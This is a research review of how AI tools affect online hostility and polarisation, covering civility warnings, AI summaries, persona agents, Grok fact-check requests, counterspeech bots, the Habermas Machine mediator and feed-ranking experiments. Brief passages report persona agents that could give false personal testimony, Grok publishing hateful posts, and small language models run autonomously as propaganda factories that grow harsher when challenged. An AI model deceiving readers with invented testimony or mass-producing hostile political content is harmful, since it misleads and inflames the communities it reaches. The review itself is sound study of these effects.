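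In an earlier month-long trial, 54% of 47 users said the warnings had kept them out of fights. But 62% often saw warnings they thought were unnecessary, and one felt that the tool flagged everything as in danger. The participants had signed up for a study of incivility, on a forum that already values politeness. The researchers screened out accounts with no history there because they feared that trolls would try to trigger the warnings.

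In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot about it. Over the next month, the invited users' behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

Nearly half of the ConvoWizard users wanted the tool to explain itself better, and an LLM can provide such explanations. Møller and colleagues tested a feedback tool of this kind. When people revised their comments on basic income after using it, they most often changed the argument. Members of groups with the tool were also more likely to see other participants as sharing their values (42.5% against 33.9% in groups without AI). The rise in "dislike" reactions occurred in these groups too, perhaps because the tool was a general writing aid and did not target hostility.

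### Softer words and unchanged feelings

Some softened messages must carry the same contempt as before. One ConvoWizard user reported, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." This user may have been reconsidering the reply or learning how to get past a filter. In the study by Shahid and colleagues, GPT-4 changed a participant's description of Muslims as "hardcore" to "deep-seated religious commitment". The participant disliked the change, but someone else might have sent it, and a toxicity classifier would probably have recorded an improvement. Wang and colleagues treat expressed hostility as affective polarisation, so by their definition a forum full of rephrased messages would look less polarised even if its members' feelings had not changed.

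Readers may benefit from a polite message even if the writer feels no goodwill. In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, participants replied more respectfully when a language model's messages were respectful. The harm comes later, if a reader mistakes a polite phrase for a concession and then finds that the writer's position has not changed.

The evidence on how these tools affect writers is mixed. In the gun experiment, people who used the assistant became more willing to respect their opponents' views. They reported this in a private survey, so they had no reason to say it to impress their partners. Twitter users who got warnings also wrote fewer offensive replies later. By the end of the six weeks, the share who had written at least five replies flagged by the classifier was 12.9% lower among these users than among the others. Some had probably become more careful, but others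 may have learned which words set off the warning.

Daily use of a rephrasing tool might keep respect between members from fading, but repetition could also make the tool less effective, as it did with Twitter's warnings. Members who read "I can see that you care a lot about this" in every second reply would probably soon stop believing it.

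## AI systems that take part in the discussion

Some AI systems add their own text to a discussion instead of rephrasing people's messages. They may post a summary above a thread, reply to an insult or draft a compromise for a group to vote on. Summaries and automatic replies change what people write, while bots that confront hostile users have had mixed results. The clearest fall in disagreement came from an AI mediator, in a setup where participants never talked to one another.

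### Summaries above a thread

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites. AI-generated summaries led people to write better comments, with no consistent rise in toxicity or negative emotion. However, people engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summaries.

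Lower engagement could calm a forum, since a thread's busiest spells tend to be its most toxic, but this depends on who stops commenting. If the summary satisfies members who only wanted to know what people thought, those who came to fight may make up more of the remaining discussion. The similarity of comments to the summaries may also cause points that a summary omits to drop out of the discussion.

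The effect of a summary also depends on its type. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two types on 144 people who read simulated threads. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it pushed readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The other described the discussion in prose. It made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

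Suppose 32 of 40 comments in the invented town forum support closing the street. A percentage summary would read "80% for, 20% against". A prose summary might read "Some members expect a safer street, while others worry about deliveries", which is true but omits that one side is four times as large.

Percentages show members where everyone else stands, and learning this is one of the two causes of group polarisation. In a like-minded forum, percentages would probably speed up the drift towards the extreme. Describing members' views in prose instead might slow the drift, but partly by giving members a false picture of their own group.

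The CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the study, reports that neither type of summary affected how willing people were to join the discussion. This could be consistent with the fall in engagement that Heseltine and colleagues found, because people may be willing to comment but not bother once they know the gist.

### Agents that reply to members

Many people who post in online communities get no answer, which is one reason members stay silent. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) tested whether AI agents could help. Over four days, 221 students took part in nine discussion threads, some with only human members and others that included AI agents. Some agents were generic, and others had a persona with a particular background and way of writing.

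Without agents, 63% of participants received no reply. The share fell to 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents, though replies from the agents themselves may account for much of this drop.

The agents also led people to cover a wider range of ideas. The average similarity in meaning between human contributions fell from 0.40 without AI to about 0.30 with it. Summaries had the opposite effect, pulling comments towards a single text. An agent that answers one member at a time may instead lead each exchange in a different direction.

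The agents' messages were less varied than people's. In a separate simulation, agents continued real Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The average similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for persona agents, compared with 0.23 in the human discussions. The agents' comments were also more positive and much less toxic. The researchers found that discussion was similarly polite and narrow on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write every post. A few agents may therefore bring out more ideas from a forum's human members, but a forum dominated by agents would probably be polite and repetitive.

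The study measured tone, engagement and the variety of ideas, so it can't show whether members came to like their opponents more or less. The persona agents often told personal stories, which is a risk in political groups. In a debate about immigration, an agent that described a crime against its family would be giving false testimony, even if its tone was polite.

### Chatbots summoned into an argument

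On X, users can tag @grok under any post, and xAI's chatbot Grok answers in public. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 such requests and Grok's answers from the feature's first three months, in spring 2025. They used an LLM to sort the requests by purpose into nine categories, six of which are shown in the table.

| Purpose | Example | Share of requests |
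|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | "Who is in this picture?" | 36.6% |
| Checking a claim | "Is this true?" | 17.8% |
| Debate | "Who is right?" | 12.5% |
| Humour | "Based on my posts, roast me" | 9.9% |
| Understanding a post | "Explain this post" | 4.4% |
| Harassment | "Define woke for this idiot" | 0.4% |

About 80% of the requests to Grok were replies within an existing thread, and politics was the most common topic. People seem to use Grok mostly to look things up and rarely to abuse others.

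These labels may understate how often people use Grok to argue. Someone who tags it with "is this true?" under an opponent's post may be curious or may want to embarrass the opponent. *Fact-check?* (2026), another study of these requests, instructs coders to compare the question with the post, because the wording alone gives almost no clue to the motive. Debate made up 18.6% of requests from people who used Grok more than once, against 10.3% for one-time users.

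Grok replied after a median of 2.7 minutes. Community Notes, which are corrections that X displays once raters with different rating histories agree they are helpful, took a median of 21 hours to appear. But research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, cited by Bobek and colleagues, found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time.

When Grok rules against someone, that person often has good reason to reject the ruling. Partisans may also reject correct rulings. A warning about political bias made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, and Grok has a politically prominent owner and has itself published hateful posts.

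Grok's answers probably swayed few onlookers in this period, because the typical answer got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The study did not follow what the people in the argument did next, so it can't show whether an answer from Grok ends an argument or prolongs it.

### Public replies to hate speech

Counterspeech challenges a hateful post with a reply, as an alternative to deleting it. According to *Echoes of Norms* (2026), common strategies include correcting facts, warning of consequences, denouncing the hate and using humour. Writing such replies exhausts people and can expose them to retaliation, so researchers have tried using LLMs to write them. Counterspeech doesn't always work, whoever writes it. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) found that it reduced further hate in some studies and encouraged more in others.

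Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 LLM-written replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. In a randomised comparison, the replies reduced engagement with the tweets, by more than 20% for tweets that had at least ten views. Lower engagement could affect the tone of a forum, because people take visible abuse as a sign of what is normal there. The result does not show that the people who posted the tweets became less hateful.

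Bär and colleagues ran a field experiment that looked at what hateful users posted after receiving counterspeech. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) report in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* that LLM replies tailored to the hateful post could backfire and increase toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

One possible reason is that a tailored reply responds to the commenter's argument and so invites an answer, while a warning leaves little to argue with. Tailored replies may also sound artificial. Cima and colleagues note that people may react badly if they feel an automated tool has deceived or dismissed them.

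Besides warnings, replies that appeal to empathy have also worked. In a 2021 field experiment, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues found that such replies could reduce racist hate speech. But those replies did not come from an LLM, and *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that some studies have found machine-written counterspeech less persuasive than human-written counterspeech.

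Cima and colleagues tested which kinds of tailoring help. They had a small LLM from 2023 answer toxic comments from political communities on Reddit in 36 different ways. Among other things, they varied whether the model had seen earlier messages in the thread, the commenter's past comments or examples of the community's style. Raters found replies more suitable and persuasive than generic ones when the model had simply seen the conversation and the commenter's history. Many other combinations were no better, and some were worse.

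The raters had not written the toxic comments, so these results don't contradict the field experiment by Bär and colleagues. A reply can persuade onlookers and still anger the person it answers. Tailoring a reply to a person's history also comes close to manipulation, a concern Cima and colleagues raise about personalised messages in general.

### Private talks with hostile commenters

A public reply challenges the author in front of an audience. In their Reddit experiment, Foote and colleagues tried private conversations instead. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they contacted people whose comments had been removed from communities such as r/india and r/aww, a forum for cute pictures and videos. They included only people whose comments Perspective also rated as clearly toxic.

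About 12% of those invited, 893 people, agreed to take part without payment. A randomly chosen control group heard nothing more, and the rest got a message from a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. The first bots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and some bots told stories or cited the community's rules.

Many people found these bots condescending. In a second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them open with a general question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

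| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations in which the person reflected on their behaviour | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility from the person | 29% | 11% |

The second approach produced better conversations but attracted fewer people. Even if everyone who accepted had talked to a bot, only about 2% of people invited in the first wave and 3% in the second wave would have reflected on their behaviour.

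Some participants reflected on their behaviour in these conversations. One described being lonely and answering rejection with "pent-up anger and sadness", and another planned to "spread less toxicity online". But over the next four weeks, none of the bots made a statistically significant difference to the average toxicity of people's comments, the share of comments that were toxic or the chance that moderators would remove another comment.

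One explanation is that the people who reflected had little to improve. Participants with more toxic records were more likely to have hostile conversations, so those who reflected were probably mostly people who rarely wrote toxic comments. Suppose each participant writes 100 comments a month, 2 of them toxic, and a third of the participants cut this to 1. The group's average would fall only from 2 to about 1.7, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

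Participants may also have learned little from the conversations. Many already knew that their comments were toxic, and some said this did not bother them. Others may have expressed regret to make a good impression. Foote and colleagues also considered whether improvement in some people had cancelled out worsening in others. This seems unlikely, because neither reflection nor hostility in a conversation predicted how a person's behaviour changed.

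Timing could be another reason. People often turn hostile when something in a thread provokes them, and talking about an old comment does nothing to prevent the next provocation. One participant said that when somebody is rude, "I'll generally behave a similar way back." Twitter's warnings, which appeared just as people were about to post, reduced offensive replies a little. Newer models might hold better conversations than the ones in this experiment, but those conversations would still take place after the comment had been posted.

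### A mediator that drafts common ground

A mediator can replace the argument with a procedure. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a system, built at Google DeepMind, with 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like this:

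1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They write in private and never talk to one another.
2. An LLM uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second LLM, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the drafts that did best.
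5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each then criticises the winner in private.
6. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

The result depends on how the system counts the votes. Suppose five members of the town forum have three drafts to choose from.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
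| Two supporters of closure | Close the street | Close it on Saturdays | Keep it open |
| One supporter of closure | Close it on Saturdays | Close the street | Keep it open |
| Two opponents | Keep it open | Close it on Saturdays | Close the street |

Suppose five group members are choosing between closing a street, keeping it open and a Saturday compromise. If only first choices counted, the compromise would come last with one vote. But three members prefer it to full closure, and three prefer it to keeping the street open. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. It picks the draft that beats each of the others in one-to-one contests, if there is one. They report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win the groups' endorsement.

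Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so this does not show that the system outperforms professional mediators.

The researchers measured division as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of the question. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points, a 4-to-1 group scores 60 and a unanimous one scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. That is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one in five groups, since a person who does so in a 3-to-2 group adds 40 points to its score.

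In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Their scores did not change, so the mediation had an effect that reading other opinions alone did not. But these groups couldn't discuss the question, so the experiment does not show that the machine works better than an ordinary conversation. Groups also appeared to converge in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

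Agreement within a group does not always make the wider community less divided. When four of five members favour a policy and the fifth adopts their view, the group moves further towards the position most of its members already held, which is also how like-minded groups polarise. In the experiments, the majority grew in about 30% of the rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. If left-leaning and right-leaning groups each became unanimous in this way, the population could end up more divided.

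Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly to see whether different groups moved in the same direction. The 200 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence of a shared shift on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The analysis was exploratory, but the shifts suggest that the groups were not just following their own majorities.

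The scores measure participants' positions, not their feelings. Participants never exchanged messages, so they had no chance to insult their opponents or to find that they liked them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may deprive people of the relationships they would build in person. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, tests a design closer to a forum, in which people vote on AI-written consensus statements as they discuss a question.

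Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to steer their deliberations towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the system's targets, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

Tessler and colleagues answer part of this objection. They say a group statement can include several opinions, and people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it. The revised statements also gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their average share of the group (36% compared with 29%).

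The machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a well-written but false statement. The researchers vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the results give little evidence of how well the machine would work among people who are already insulting each other.

Recruiting people may be harder than mediating between them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In an online group, the members who did so would probably be those with the most time and the most trust in AI, and the others might not accept a statement they had no part in.

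## AI ranking of what people see

Software chooses the order of posts for everyone who opens Facebook or X, whereas an AI mediator reaches only people who agree to use it. Changing the order alters what people read without rewriting any posts. Some experiments on real feeds have shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, while others have found no effect on those feelings.

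### Why hostile posts rise

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and each read a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and puts them in order, with adverts in between. Platforms earn their money from the adverts, so they look for the order that keeps people on the site. They can't measure how much someone will enjoy a post, so they predict what that person will do with it, a method called engagement ranking. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten actions, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

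A simple ranking system multiplies the chance of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, and the invented town forum has two new posts. A photo of the street fair has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. "People who drive to the bakery are lazy idiots" has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 and ranks first. Readers are less likely to like it, but the system counts an angry reply as much as a friendly one.

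*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed amplified posts that conflicted with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to such posts to confront them, which leads the feed to show Democrats more of them, but they have not tested this explanation experimentally.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users rate the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed, in mixed order. The algorithm's posts expressed more hostility towards a political opponent (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its political posts expressed much more anger (0.75). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

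These users said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the newest ones, which undercuts any defence by platforms that they are giving people what they want. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because fewer posts attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility largely fixed this problem.

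Removing hostile posts costs platforms money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), by one of the researchers, reports 742 participants. People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the sites and saw fewer adverts. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts make people curious.

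People with cleaner feeds also wrote less toxic posts. This is some of the best evidence that people copy the tone of what they see, because the researchers assigned the cleaner feeds at random and did not alter what participants wrote.

### Scoring posts and changing the feed

Researchers rarely have access to a platform's own ranking system, so most of these experiments use a browser extension that changes the feed on its way to the screen:

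1. The extension collects the posts that the platform is about to show.
2. A classifier or an LLM scores each post, for example for hostility or for bridging value, meaning how likely people on both sides of a divide are to value it.
3. A program moves posts up or down according to their scores, removes some, or inserts others from elsewhere.
4. The user sees the altered feed in place of the original.

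*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM to score the hostility of political posts. The LLM checked each post for eight things: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, social distance from opponents, and a biased reading of politicised facts. The system re-ranked posts with at least four. For example, a post that calls opponents traitors and rejects any deal or friendship with them scores 3 and stays where it is. If it also says the government should ignore the courts, it scores 4 and moves down. The approach grew out of *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists'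 survey measures into instructions for a ranking system.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a formula for one of their systems:

score = *B* − ½*P* − ½*T*

*B* is the average of six ratings for bridging qualities, such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion. *P* covers divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and *T* covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. The ratings came from an experimental part of Google's Perspective API. This table applies the formula to three invented comments with invented ratings.

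| Comment | *B* | *P* | *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother can't walk far. Could disabled drivers still use the street?" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "I lost my shop because selfish people like you wanted a cycle path." | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| "The meeting starts at seven on Thursday." | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A system that used *B* alone would put the shopkeeper's comment second because it tells a personal story. The penalties move it below the meeting notice. The objection that civility tools can silence justified anger therefore also applies to ranking, which would lower the comment without warning the shopkeeper.

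The scores can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped a rating for nuance because it mostly tracked comment length. In another of their systems, an LLM estimated how much an average Democrat and an average Republican would value each post, but the researchers did not systematically check these estimates against the views of real partisans.

### A week of altered feeds on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested their scoring in July and August 2024 and published the results in *Science* in 2025. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers altered feeds only in the last seven.

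The researchers ran two trials at the same time. In one, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each trial had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
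| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Range compatible with the data | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness reported while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both ranges come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller than the averages. The findings are more convincing because the two trials gave matching results in opposite directions. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, but the change in warmth remained. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

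The extension pushed down an average of 85 posts per person per day in one trial and inserted only 11 in the other, but feelings moved by about the same amount. Adding a few attacks on the other side may do as much harm as removing nearly all of them does good, though the ranges are too wide to be sure.

Unlike Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the team found no measurable change in time on the site, reposts or likes. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by ranking this kind of hostile post lower, even if it would lose much more by removing all toxic posts. However, the experiment was shorter than the one on toxic posts, and a larger one might find a small loss of engagement.

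### Five rankers over six months

Stray and colleagues wanted to know whether such effects would last and appear on other platforms. They invited other researchers to propose ranking systems. A panel of judges chose three, and the team added two that used the Perspective API. Survey companies contacted more than 250,000 Americans to find people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and would install a browser extension.

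The final sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election. Each person was randomly assigned to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. Each ranker worked on all three sites. The extension altered roughly the first 50 posts each time a page loaded. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration.

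The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | Experiences on the sites |
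|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with bridging qualities up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic and divisive ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that break party stereotypes, such as a Democrat who opposes reparations | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
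| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was 1.5 points smaller with the new rankers, against an average gap of 40.4. This result is less certain than the one for the index, because the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to almost no change. People seemed to warm to the other party and cool towards their own by similar amounts. As in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, part of the smaller gap may therefore come from weaker loyalty to their own party.

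All five estimates point the same way, but the researchers compared all five groups with the same control group, so anything unusual about that group would skew every result. The differences between the rankers are too small to show which is best. The Perspective-based ranker with the better result did have a plausible advantage over the other, because it removed outrage from view as well as promoting courtesy. Anyone who wants to copy it will need a different classifier once the Perspective API closes.

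Participants did not enjoy every change. The last column of the table combines their answers to four questions, such as whether they had made a meaningful connection on a site or seen something there that was bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline in this combined score. News is often upsetting, and both rankers filled part of the feed with posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

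The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers report that, across all five rankers, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook (about 7% of average use on a computer), 0.20 less on Reddit (11%) and 0.32 more on X (11%). These figures are almost identical to those for the two Perspective-based rankers alone, so they probably don't describe the other three. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives smaller changes in the same direction, with 0.29 minutes less on Facebook, 0.12 less on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. The gain on X is less than half the reported one, and one ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time there by half a minute.

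Even the smaller gain suggests that X's current order is not the most engaging one possible. It gives X a commercial reason to try such rankers, while Facebook and Reddit would probably lose a little engagement.

### Experiments that found no effect on feelings

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Other experiments removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. Stray and colleagues summarise the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

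Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar test without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything larger than a small effect.

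People who had been using the chronological feed and switched the algorithm on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and they began to follow conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. They probably kept seeing many of the same views, because they still followed the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

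The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be certain. If that is right, X's algorithm moved the two camps' positions further apart without changing how they felt about each other. The result also makes the null findings from Meta weaker evidence that algorithms do no harm, since switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

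The null results and the positive ones are compatible. A chronological feed does not favour engaging posts, but it still shows what the accounts a person follows have written, including hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all posts of a kind that seemed likely to make people dislike their opponents. The content of a feed may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm orders it. Milli and colleagues add that the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram could not measure how ranking changes what people write. Users who learn that angry posts reach more people may write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too.

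### How much is 1.5 points?

Stray and colleagues compare their result with the growth of affective polarisation in the United States, which they put at about 0.6 points a year over four decades. At that rate, a fall of 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of growth. The 1978 and 2024 survey figures given earlier imply the same rate.

The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would feel. The gap drops once, so if the long-run rise continued, the gap would return to its starting level after two and a half years, though it would still be 1.5 points lower than it would have been otherwise. The drop is also small compared with the differences between people. If one person with a new ranker and one without were picked at random, the first would have the smaller gap about 51 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

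Ranking looks weaker than other remedies at first, but it works on every visit and reaches people who would never volunteer for a conversation with an opponent. A review the team cites found that attempts to reduce partisan dislike produced an average improvement of 5.4 points. Most of those attempts were single sessions, and their effects tend to fade, as they did after the video calls and chatbot conversations. Participants in the six-month experiment had used the ranking system for three to four months by the last survey, so they had probably got used to it.

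The effect could be larger if a whole platform made the change. The extension did not work on phones, where most people read social media, and it changed only participants' feeds. With a platform-wide change, a participant's friends would also see calmer feeds and might write calmer posts, and politicians and journalists might adjust to the new ranking. But people could also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming any friendlier, like the Twitter users who disguised their swear words. It is unclear from the experiments which response would be more common.

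### Simulated users

Outside researchers can't rebuild a large platform to test these wider effects, so some simulate one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used LLMs to simulate 500 users, each with a profile drawn from the American National Election Studies that included age, party, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked one user, who could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

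The simulated network soon resembled a real social media site. About 92% of links between partisans connected members of the same party, 10% of posts received 90% of reposts, and users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers. The researchers then tested six remedies in deliberately extreme forms.

| Remedy | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | Spread attention much more evenly, but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence |
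| Show less-reposted posts first | Spread attention somewhat more evenly, with no effect on party division |
| Boost posts from the other party | Changed little, because users still engaged with their own side |
| Boost posts with bridging qualities | Weakened the link between extreme views and influence and cut same-party links to about 87%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts |
| Hide counts of followers and reposts | Changed little, though users followed and reposted more |
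| Hide user profiles | Changed little |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may have a more basic cause than ranking. People repost what provokes them, reposts win followers, and followers decide what others see next. If so, reordering posts can only partly solve the problem.

The simulation did not measure feelings, so it does not contradict the small gains in feelings found in experiments with real people. It is harder to reconcile with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's chronological feed contained fewer partisan and hostile posts than its engagement-ranked feed, because in the simulation a chronological feed gave extreme users more influence. The two measures differ, so both results could be true, but nobody has tested the simulated result on a real platform.

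Some evidence suggests that groups of LLMs behave like groups of people. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024) studied 33,299 chatbots on an artificial social network and found that they formed communities with others that used the same language or posted similar content. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared a simulated remedy with an experiment on people. Adding news posts to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users raised their engagement with news, as it had for real users, and the increase was similar relative to the dose.

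Reproducing a known pattern is a weak test, however. An LLM's training data contains many descriptions of partisans who follow their own side, and a profile that names the user's party prompts the model to imitate them. It could produce the right network for the wrong reason and then respond wrongly to a remedy. The match with real people on news posts is better evidence, but it covers what users click on, not how they feel. In the headline experiment by Feroz and Kunst, simulated readers responded to milder wording but real readers did not. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that simulations rest on strong assumptions that researchers often cannot test. Simulated users seem good enough to suggest which remedies deserve a trial, but not to estimate how much a remedy would help or to rule one out.

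Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend running such trials on open platforms like Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds for real users. Northwestern University (2026) reports such a trial, which assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the reach of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

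## Hostile content made with AI, and hostility about AI

Some people use generative AI to start quarrels or make them worse. Documented cases include racist videos, antisemitic replies and invented life stories, and some researchers expect organised campaigns on a much larger scale. AI's ability to produce such material is well established, but its effects on the people who see it are much less understood. Online groups have also begun to quarrel about AI itself.

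### What AI changes for someone who wants a quarrel

People who wanted to fill a forum with abuse used to have to write it, copy it or pay others to write it. An LLM can now do most of that work for almost nothing. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had small language models write political messages in the voices of invented characters and found that the whole process could run on ordinary computers without human help. The description of the character influenced the messages more than the choice of model did. An AI company's rules for its own chatbot cannot stop this, because people can run small models themselves.

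When the characters had to answer counterarguments, they also kept more closely to their assigned ideology and produced harsher, more extreme content. A program doesn't get tired or bored and drop a quarrel as a person might, so a forum member who argues back may only prompt harsher replies.

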